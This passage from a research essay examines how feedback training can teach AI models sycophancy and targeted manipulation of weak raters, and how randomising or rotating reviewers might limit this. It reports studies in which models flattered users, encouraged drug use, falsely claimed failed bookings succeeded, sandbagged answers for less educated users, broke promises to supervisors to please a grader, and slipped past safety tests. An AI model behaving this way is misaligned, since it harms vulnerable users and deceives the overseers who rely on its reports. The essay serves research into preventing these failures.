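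These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so nobody was flattering them. They also couldn't look anything up. Like Wen's evaluators, they seem to have made mistakes more because they couldn't check a convincing argument than because they liked praise.

Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning on such rewards, but others shrank when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers. The covariance formula predicts these mixed effects if the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others. The models were also sycophantic before reinforcement learning started, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause.

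The latest test narrows the explanation further. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) points out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. The researchers had an AI model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In two checks, the model's grades matched human ones on about 92% of the items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

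| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are small, and in most comparisons the two answers agreed with the user equally. In Anthropic's data, the gap is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which is how sensible raters would behave. The pattern in Chatbot Arena is worrying, because the largest gap of all is in cases where the user was morally in the wrong. Its voters are ordinary users who judge answers to their own prompts, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to cause the most trouble. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries rated answers for a study of diverse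 values. When the user made an invalid moral claim, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. But the sites attract different conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who rates.

Even a small gap in the labels may cause harm after training. When the two answers in Anthropic's data differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, close to the 60% that grew to 94% in the worked example. Most of that agreement may have been warranted. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a reward model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where the user was right, then apply it where the user is wrong. Training would then produce sycophancy even though no rater had made a mistake, and better raters wouldn't prevent it. The researchers didn't train models on these datasets, so this remains only a possibility.

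They trained models on scores from AI judges. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had a model write a grading rubric for each. One rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one model with a rubric that emphasised it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. The first group of models ended up agreeing inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The difference grew steadily from 0.3 points after ten training steps to 3 points after a thousand. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. Replacing human raters with an AI judge therefore doesn't remove the problem if the judge's instructions contain the same bias.

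### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update on April 28 because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

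The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when users' ratings look good.

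This is the clearest public case of misleading user approval, and a few skilled judges who disagreed with the majority turned out to be right. It doesn't prove that most users made the same mistake. OpenAI looked at overall figures, which could rise because many users liked the update a little or because some liked it a lot. The company also called its explanation an early assessment, and it had made several changes to the model at once. Users may also have accurately reported what they enjoyed, since a reply can be pleasant and still be bad advice.

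### Do shared errors matter more than weak links?

There is a good case that most raters share some errors and that training magnifies them. The evaluators in Wen's study had passed a screening test, had money at stake and worked hard. Screening out the worst raters did not protect the rest from being misled, and after the model was trained with RLHF, they still approved about two thirds of its wrong answers to questions.

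Training also rewards a model more for exploiting errors that most raters share. Suppose everyone in a pool approves 41% of wrong answers. A style of argument that raises everyone's rate to 65% raises the pool's average by 24 percentage points. A style that works only on a weak tenth of the pool raises the average by about 6 points, even if those raters then approve every wrong answer. The model also needs no cue about who is rating, because the same answer works on nearly everyone. Checking whether raters agree won't catch a shared error.

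But weak raters can add to a shared error, and a few of them may be enough to make training increase it. Suppose careful raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one 45% of the time, and weak raters prefer it 90% of the time. If one label in five comes from a weak rater, flattery wins 54% of the labels. With a starting share of 20% and τ = 0.1, training on the careful raters' labels alone cuts flattery to about 3%, while training on the mixed labels raises it to about 55%. Training increases flattery when it wins more than half the labels, and the careful raters' shared error already brings it close to half. Weak raters therefore need to supply only a ninth of the labels to reach that point, instead of a third.

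The people whom Wen and colleagues dropped show how the two problems might combine in an unscreened pool. Suppose all ten people dropped from question answering would have approved every wrong answer, which is probably too harsh. The false approval rate for all 45 people would then have been 54% rather than 41% before RLHF with the first reward model, and 73% rather than 65% after it. Screening helps in both cases, but less after training, because the careful evaluators then approve wrong answers at a rate closer to that of the careless ones, which also makes the weak links harder to spot.

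Nobody has measured how the two effects combine. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with varying ability as a limitation of their study. Researchers could repeat the study without the screening and have each person judge enough wrong answers to estimate their false approval rate. This would show whether RLHF misleads the weakest raters more than the others or makes all raters equally likely to approve wrong answers.

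## Whether a model can tell which raters are weak

Weak raters and shared errors can corrupt training even if a model behaves the same way with every rater. The concern that a model will target weak raters depends on a fourth premise, which is that something in the model's input distinguishes weak raters from careful ones and that training rewards the model for acting on the difference. If this premise holds, the resulting fault is hard to notice because careful raters who review their own conversations will find nothing wrong.

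### Learned habits and deliberate guesses

Training might teach a model to respond differently to different cues even if the model doesn't represent that a person is judging it. If users who write in a certain style reward flattery and other users punish it, the learning algorithm makes flattery more common in replies to that style and rarer elsewhere.

A model might also reason about who will judge its answer, guess what that person knows or likes, and write accordingly. This demands more of the model, which has to understand that someone is scoring it and make a useful guess about them. But it would also let the model adapt to kinds of raters that were absent from its training.

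Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives an early account of such reasoning. It describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a powerful model, Alex, with human feedback on many kinds of task. Alex understands how Magma trains it and how its designers think. Because people make systematic errors of judgment, Alex can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest.

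In the essay's *Appendices*, published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra considers whether Magma could fix this by collecting feedback from people with very different values, knowledge and misconceptions, so that their errors cancel out. Cotra grants that Alex might manipulate people less if it can't tell who they are. But Alex could pick up cues about the "general kind of person" likely to evaluate it, then guess their knowledge, politics and biases. It could also use tactics that work on nearly everyone, such as flattery.

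This was a thought experiment, and Cotra thought the models of 2022 were not creative or self-aware enough to test it on. Researchers have since tested parts of it.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The main experiment on targeting as a learned habit comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Another AI model wrote about 130,000 opening situations. A language model, usually a second copy of Llama, then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

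The conversations were of four kinds. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling or drug use. In the second, they wanted to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure. In the third, they asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they asked about politics.

In each round of training, the model held many conversations, and the researchers gave a thumbs-up to the highest-rated sixteenth and a thumbs-down to the lowest-rated sixteenth. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. This method suits such feedback because, unlike ordinary RLHF, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated model then held the next round of conversations.

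When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with even extreme political views. The researchers saw similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

They tested targeting in the therapy conversations by splitting the users into two groups. Susceptible users, who are weak links in the strict sense, rewarded replies that endorsed what they wanted to do, even if it was harmful. The other users rewarded sound advice. Each user's message came with a short profile that included character traits implying either that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions.

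The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as that share fell.

The way the researchers chose conversations may help explain why so few users had so much influence. In the earlier example of accurate and flattering answers, targeting 2% of raters would win only 1.6% more comparisons, a gain that noise could easily hide. In this study, only 6.25% of conversations received a thumbs-up. If the researchers ranked all users together, as their pseudocode suggests, and susceptible users gave the highest ratings, then 2% of users could have supplied up to 32% (2/6.25) of the approved conversations. Real feedback may have a similar bias, since users choose when to give it and those with strong reactions may do so more often.

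### How clear the cue was

A profile that implies gullibility is an unusually strong hint, so Williams and colleagues tried other ways of distinguishing the two groups, this time with half of the users susceptible.

| What distinguished susceptible users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the profile (red or blue) | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the original traits |
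| No profile, but fairly clear hints in the message | Harmful behaviour, also faster |
| No profile, and only faint hints in the message | Struggled to tell the groups apart in one exchange, but had no trouble with two |
| Nothing in the opening message | Harmful in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |

The result for favourite colour shows that the cue needn't be a trait that makes raters easier to fool. In this experiment, liking red predicted who would approve of bad advice, and the model learned the connection. The researchers suspect that the profiles implying gullibility slowed learning because they made the model more careful at first.

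In the last row, the model could identify susceptible users only from what they said later in the conversation, and it often got them wrong. These mistakes matter much more when weak raters are rare. If only 2% of users were susceptible and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would behave harmfully with 21.1% of all users, made up of 1.5% who were susceptible and 19.6% who were not. About 93% of its harmful conversations would then be with people who mark such replies down, so training should discourage the harmful behavior unless the model found a better cue. However, Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the share of susceptible users.

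The finding about 2% of users therefore depends on a nearly perfect cue. Consider the example where flattery wins once weak raters supply a third of the labels. If only 2% of raters were weak, a cue would have to be about 25 times as common among them as among other raters for flattery to win. A trait found only in susceptible users easily meets that requirement. The researchers didn't report a test that combined a rare group with a faint cue.

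### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

Standard safety tests often failed to detect the change. Even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, training often had little effect on the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the therapy users did so, the scores were no different from the original model's. This makes sense if the test questions don't contain the cue. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, though nobody planted this one on purpose.

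The researchers then mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. But this improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also had another AI model read the training conversations and remove any with harmful replies. This often helped, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained.

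AI judges could recognise the harm in the therapy and political conversations when they looked at the kind of conversation the model had trained on. They did less well with bookings and risky decisions, where the manipulation was subtler. A developer can check conversations of the kind used in training, but an outside tester with a standard set of questions may never use the cue that triggers the harmful behaviour.

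The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, and often included plans to manipulate users for the users' own benefit. When the researchers confronted the model about treating people differently, it either refused to continue or admitted to tailoring its answers. The training hadn't involved any written reasoning, however, and the researchers warn that such text may not reflect what produced the answer. Although the text looks like deliberate reasoning about the user, the model may have learned a habit first and produced the justification afterwards.

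### No real users took part

The most important limit of the experiment is that all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's feedback would be very costly, and could be unethical when the subject is addiction or violence. A language model playing a gullible user probably behaves more uniformly than gullible people do, which would make the pattern easier to learn. In most settings, the simulated user was also a copy of the model being trained, and a copy of itself may be easier for a model to please than a person.

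The researchers reply that the simulation only has to describe a small minority of real users who reward harmful answers in some recognisable circumstances. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases are consistent with targeting but don't establish it, because we don't know how the same chatbots would have answered other users who sent similar messages.

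The experiment shows that a common type of training can teach a model to target weak raters when those raters reward bad answers and a clear cue identifies them. It is uncertain whether either condition holds for real raters.

### What a model knows about its rater

Williams and colleagues raise a strong objection to extending their result to paid annotators. The model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer. If a vendor sends each conversation to whichever rater is free, the model can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can only learn what works on average across the pool, which depends on the errors raters share rather than on which raters are weak.

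The objection applies to much of RLHF, but a model can still use the subject of a question as a cue to how well raters will judge the answer. If most raters judge poems well and chemistry badly, a model can learn to be accurate about poems and merely persuasive about chemistry without knowing who will rate either answer. Vendors can reduce this problem by hiring specialists.

Williams and colleagues make an exception for annotators who talk to the model themselves, as in the data Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). These annotators' messages are part of the model's input. But *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) explains that for half of the task, Anthropic asked crowd workers to write prompts that would provoke harmful answers. A worker who pretends to want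 help with a crime reveals less about themselves than someone asking for their own benefit.

Ordinary users reveal the most about themselves to a model, since they rate their own conversations and some chatbots remember facts from earlier ones. A programmer who approves an agent's commands may have worked with it for hours, so the agent has a record of what that person questioned and what they approved. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for user feedback and least plausible for anonymous raters who judge other people's conversations. Developers can widen this difference by hiding from the model who will rate an answer.

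### What a conversation reveals

Research on personalised chatbots divides adapting to a user into two steps. *IP-Dialog* (2025) defines *implicit personalisation* as inferring a user's unstated attributes from past dialogue and then using them to shape the answer. A model that targeted weak raters would do the same, but the attribute it inferred would be how readily a rater approves bad answers.

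*Beyond PII* (2025) reports that language models can estimate a writer's location, age, income and sex from ordinary text. Deleting names and places offers little protection, because a mention of a local landmark can still reveal the city. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

Whether a chatbot forms a picture of its user is harder to establish. In 2024 Chen and co-authors used the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat, an older Meta model, to predict a user's age, gender, education and social status with 94–98% accuracy. They took this as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the predictions with a program that only counted words and short strings of letters. The program did about as well, scoring 97% for education compared with 96% from the model's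 internal activity. The high accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model has an internal picture of the user, though it may still have one.

Learned targeting hardly depends on whether the model has such a picture. If simple word counts can separate two groups of users, training can attach different behaviour to those words. But these users were played by AI models and probably fitted their roles too neatly. When the program was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, its accuracy fell to 76–90%, because part of what it had learned was the first model's style.

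A model that can guess a rater's education may also be unable to guess their false approval rate. A graduate may approve a wrong legal answer that a mechanic would question, and either may stop reading late in the day. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits hardly predicted which raters were inconsistent, so even a model that inferred such traits perfectly might be poor at finding weak raters.

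What a person says about the subject is probably a better cue. A user who states a false belief reveals a gap in their knowledge on the point where a wrong answer might please them, so the model doesn't have to guess their background. Ordinary sycophancy already works this way, and can be seen as a mild form of targeting applied one question at a time.

### Worse answers for less educated users

A few studies have directly tested whether models give worse answers to people who seem less able to check them. In 2022, Ethan Perez and co-authors added a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They reported that models gave more wrong answers when the user seemed uneducated, and called this *sandbagging*, a word for deliberately performing below one's ability.

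In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to reproduce the effect. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 750 reasoning problems they had checked by hand. Accuracy fell by about 1% with a biography of either an educated or an uneducated user, which could be due to chance. The models did 0.1% better for the uneducated user.

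*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small version of Llama 3 answer less accurately when a biography describes the user as less educated or as a non-native English speaker. The models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 school science questions. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate for both groups than when they had no biography. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not significant for GPT-4. Accuracy fell furthest for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

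The choice of questions may explain why the two studies disagree. Two of the models appear in both, but Vaugrante and colleagues used problems in arithmetic, common sense and other reasoning, which often have no popular wrong answer for an uneducated person to believe. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong. If this explanation is right, the effect is real but limited to subjects where a model can associate a kind of person with a particular mistake.

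Even then, approval-seeking is only one possible cause. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed what they already believed, which would teach models to give such people less accurate answers. They also point to prejudice in the text that models learn from. Some details of their results fit prejudice or imitation better than approval-seeking. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions that came with a biography of a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography. In some replies it mocked the user with imitations of broken English, which few raters would reward.

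Models may also match the quality of their answers to how well the prompt is written. In the *Appendices*, Cotra mentions that GPT-3, an early language model, became less accurate when questions had poor spelling and grammar. A model that has learned to continue text may do this without any training on human approval.

None of these studies trained a model on feedback from less educated people, so they can't separate the explanations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, and that people don't normally introduce themselves this way. The results show that a model's accuracy can depend on who seems to be asking, but not that it learned this from weak raters.

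### Models that side with their grader

The evidence that models reason deliberately about a judge is more recent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader here is an automated process that scores answers during training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

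They couldn't simply tell a model what its grader wanted, because it might not believe them or might recognise a test. Instead, they made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The measure of grader-following is

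gap = share of broken promises if the grader rewards completion − share if the grader rewards honesty

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader in both conditions, even though OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders. Its choices between users and leaders changed much less, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to everyone.

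Sometimes the reasoning was explicit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of this work, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4. In related work, researchers at OpenAI found that models think more about how they are being graded or watched as this kind of training goes on. The models' guesses can be wrong, and the researchers rarely found such reasoning in ordinary ChatGPT use.

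This supports one part of Cotra's account, because a model can give its judge what it thinks the judge wants, against its developers' wishes. But the judge was a program with a single preference, and the researchers had given the model its belief about that preference. A model that targeted weak raters would have to work out for itself that a person was judging, what kind of person, and which mistakes they tended to make. Højmark and colleagues didn't test any of those steps. Their evidence for growth over training also comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and they note that other runs could differ.

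### How much personalisation adds

Identifying a weak rater would help a model only if tailoring its answer to that person won more approval than giving an answer that works on everyone. Studies of persuasion offer some indirect evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale.

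The researchers tried to personalise persuasion by telling the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training models on personalised conversations, or using a reward model that considered personal details when choosing replies. On average, these methods added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and none added more than 1 point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.3. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This favours the view that models exploit errors people share, rather than target individuals, because packing a reply with doubtful facts seems to work on people in general.

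Other studies have found larger effects. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic details about its opponent, but large studies have found little gain over a strong general prompt. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests the findings may conflict because researchers personalise in different ways, with some giving the model a person's opinions and others giving it their age or sex.

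A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If personalisation did nothing for 98% of participants and moved the other 2% by 21.5 points, the average would be 0.43. Nothing indicates that this happened in the British study, but its average doesn't rule it out. *Sensed but Not Told* also describes an experiment in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended partly on people's knowledge of the topic and involvement in it. Knowledge and involvement are closer to skill and vigilance than age or sex is.

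Persuading people is still only roughly comparable to getting good ratings from them. Changing someone's opinion about immigration may be much harder than getting them to click thumbs-up on a pleasant answer, and a rater who isn't reading the answers can approve one without being persuaded.

### The missing test with real raters

No published experiment appears to have tested the fourth premise, that a model can tell which raters are weak, on real raters. Wen and colleagues used real people, but they judged answers to other people's tasks and gave the model no cues about themselves. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model had cues about users and targeted some of them, but the users were not real people.

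Researchers could test this directly by first measuring each rater's false approval rate. The raters would then talk to a model and judge its answers, and the researchers would train the model on those judgments. They could then have weak and careful raters ask the model the same questions and check whether it made more mistakes with the weak ones. The mistakes could be harmless, such as wrong historical dates, which would avoid the ethical problem of encouraging addiction.

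Researchers with access to rater records could first run a cheaper study to check whether a simple program can identify weak raters from the messages they write. If the program did no better than chance, that would be good but not conclusive evidence that models can't learn to target weak raters either. If it did better, how much better would matter, because a faint cue wouldn't be enough for flattery to be the better strategy, and nobody knows whether real conversations contain a stronger one.

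## Rotating reviewers and assigning them at random

Nobody yet knows whether a model can recognise weak raters from real conversations. An organisation can still make that ability less useful by changing who reviews what, even if it doesn't know which reviewers are weak. People often confuse three ways of doing this.

*Rotation* changes who reviews over time, for example by moving each reviewer to another project every month. This disrupts what develops between a reviewer and a system, such as the reviewer's trust or the system's record of what that person lets through. It weakens the fourth premise, that a model can tell which raters are weak, but only if the model relies on its history with a particular reviewer. *Random assignment* makes the next reviewer unpredictable. It weakens the second premise, that weak raters' mistakes affect the verdict, by limiting how much of the work can reach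 any one of them. *Blinding* hides the reviewer's identity from the model, which directly weakens the fourth premise.

An organisation can rotate reviewers, assign them at random or hide their identities without doing the other two. If it publishes a rota a month ahead, the reviewers change, but anyone who reads the rota knows who will be on duty on a given day. If it assigns reviewers at random but shows the reviewer's name at the top of the conversation, the model can still adapt to that person. And if one weak rater judges all the legal questions, hiding the rater's name does little, because training will still teach the model to answer legal questions in whatever way that rater rewards.

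### Capping the chance of any pairing

Random assignment is best developed at scientific conferences, which assign thousands of papers to reviewers. Reviewers usually bid for papers, and software matches them using the bids and each paper's similarity to the reviewer's own publications. Some reviewers have abused this by bidding for friends' papers to praise them, or for papers they dislike to get them rejected. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed capping the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper.

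Let S(r, p) be the score for how well reviewer r matches paper p, and F(r, p) the probability that r gets p. The software chooses the probabilities that

maximise Σ S(r, p) × F(r, p), summed over all reviewers and papers

subject to

- 0 ≤ F(r, p) ≤ q for every reviewer and paper
- Σ F(r, p) over all papers ≤ k for each reviewer
- Σ F(r, p) over all reviewers = ℓ for each paper

The cap is q, the maximum number of papers per reviewer is k, and the number of reviewers each paper needs is ℓ. With q = 1, this is the ordinary problem of finding the best match. Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, and the three best candidates score 10, 8 and 5. Without a cap, the best candidate gets the paper. With q = 0.5, the top two each get it half the time, and the average score falls to 9.

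The software then turns the probabilities into an assignment. Drawing each pairing separately would give some papers too many reviewers and others none, so the software shifts probability around closed loops of reviewers and papers. When one reviewer becomes more likely to get a paper, another becomes less likely. The software picks the direction of each shift at random, with odds that keep each pairing's overall chance of being selected equal to its original probability. It repeats this until every pairing is either certain or ruled out.

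Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. A cap of 0.5 kept 90.8% of the best possible total match score. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) reports that the method lowers match quality by 5–15%.

The researchers also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bids for one paper and against all the others. Under ordinary assignment, the reviewer with the eighth-best match to the paper was certain to get it this way, and even the hundredth-best succeeded more than a quarter of the time. With the cap, nobody's chance exceeded 50%. Reviewers with very poor matches sometimes succeeded slightly more often, because the cap spreads each paper over more people.

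Even with a cap on single pairings, two allies can land on the same paper and outvote a third reviewer. Restricting arbitrary pairs of reviewers is computationally very hard, but the method can easily keep members of the same group apart. On the ICLR data, doing this with groups of 15 reviewers didn't lower match quality any further. An AI developer could use the same rule to keep raters who share a vendor and working conditions off the same panel.

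### The cap in a pool of ten

In the earlier pool of ten reviewers, nine miss 10% of flaws and one misses 80%. Even if as much work as possible goes to the weak reviewer, a cap guarantees that the careful reviewers get at least 1 − q of it, so

largest share of flaws that can pass = q × 80% + (1 − q) × 10%

| Cap q | Largest share of flaws that can pass |
|---|---|
| 1 (no cap) | 80% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
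| 0.25 | 27.5% |
| 0.1 (equal chances for all ten) | 17% |

Capping a reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper at one half still allows far more manipulation than giving every reviewer an equal chance. Conferences have reason to accept this because few people know enough to review any given paper. A company whose reviewers are interchangeable can give them all equal chances without losing expertise.

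The cap also applies to each reviewer separately, so it protects less when several are weak. If two of the ten miss 80% of flaws, a cap of 0.5 lets each take half the work, and up to 80% of flaws can pass, the same as with no cap. If all ten reviewers were equally likely to be assigned, 24% would pass.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in simulated conferences by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*. Twenty reviewers in a pool of 10,000 form a ring and give top scores to one another's papers. When the organisers assign four reviewers to each paper at random, a ring member's paper has less than a 1% chance of reaching an ally, and collusion gets only 0.243% of the ring's papers accepted. When the organisers grant each ally's bid with a probability of 30%, the figure is 71.0%. The reason is that

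chance of reaching at least one ally ≥ 1 − (1 − π)^m

where π is the probability of granting a bid and m is the number of allies. The size of the pool doesn't appear in the formula, so recruiting more reviewers can't bring the chance below this level. To keep it under 10% for a ring of 20, the organisers could grant no more than about 0.55% of such bids. Weak raters don't conspire as these simulated reviewers do, but the arithmetic applies wherever the party under review can influence who judges it.

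Repeat submissions also undermine a cap. Suppose q is 0.5 and a rejected output can go back for a new random draw, with no record of the rejection. If each verdict is independent, a flaw with a 45% chance of passing on one attempt has a 70% chance of passing within two attempts and an 83% chance within three.

A cap can also protect preference labels. In the earlier comparison of an accurate answer with a flattering one, the flattering answer wins a majority of labels once weak raters supply more than a third of them. With q = 0.5, one weak rater could supply half the labels on a subject, and flattering answers would win 60% of that subject's labels. A cap below one third would prevent any weak rater from producing such a majority alone.

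### What random assignment costs

A match score is only a software estimate of how well someone will review a paper, so a 9% loss in match score needn't mean a 9% loss in review quality. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, studied two events that had used the cap: a 2021 privacy workshop with 95 papers, and AAAI 2022, a large AI conference with 8,450. Both set q at about one half. Because the assignments were partly random, the researchers could reweight the reviews to estimate what other caps would have produced.

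At the workshop, loosening the cap would hardly have changed reviewers' reported expertise. At AAAI, caps of 0.6 or more would have raised it slightly. This is encouraging, but the reviewers rated their own expertise, and the study didn't measure how many errors they caught.

Random assignment can let many more errors through when only one person knows the subject. In the earlier example of five raters checking mathematical solutions, one expert catches every subtle error and the other four catch none. If the company sends all the solutions to the expert, no subtle errors pass. With a cap of 0.5, half of the errors pass, and with equal chances, 80% do.

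The cap therefore blocks good steering along with bad. A low cap makes sense if the system under review can influence the routing, for example through how it describes its work. If the company controls the routing and has good evidence of which reviewers are skilled, a higher cap is better.

No cap helps with shared errors, because flaws that everyone overlooks pass whoever reviews them.

Conferences, at least, have found the method practical. Saveski and colleagues report that the reviewing platform OpenReview has offered it since 2021. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) proposes a successor for conferences with more than 10,000 submissions.

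### Rotating officials to prevent bribery

Governments rotate staff so that officials don't grow too close to the people they deal with. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn, first reporting the experiment in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and then in a journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could offer up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency, to a player acting as an official, who would receive triple the amount. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that gave the firm 20 talers more, the official 6 fewer and each of the 16 other players 3 fewer. The instructions never mentioned bribery, but every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that the firm and the official would lose all their earnings.

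In an earlier experiment, 18 pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds. Abbink had 54 new players change partners at random every round, without knowing who they were paired with.

| | Same partner throughout | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Decisions that harmed the other players | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Officials in changing pairs also reciprocated offers less often. Firms in lasting pairs offered 3.43 talers more after a favourable decision than after an honest one, compared with 1.20 more in changing pairs.

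Later experiments had broadly similar results. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries reciprocated less often with strangers.

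This evidence carries over poorly to a model trained on pooled labels. A firm that pays a bribe expects a favour in return, and a lasting relationship makes the favour more likely. A model doesn't depend on a relationship with any particular rater. Training adjusts it to whatever raters in the pool have rewarded, so a habit that last month's raters approved will also work on this month's if they make the same mistakes. Rotating raters probably does little against habits learned this way.

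The comparison is closer when a person and a system have worked together before. What an agent has learned about one user's approvals is little help in predicting a new reviewer's. A reviewer who has approved an agent's work for months without trouble may also have stopped checking it. Even in these cases, Abbink's result is better evidence for frequent, unpredictable changes than for a fixed rota, because players changed partners every round and never knew who came next.

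### Rotating financial auditors

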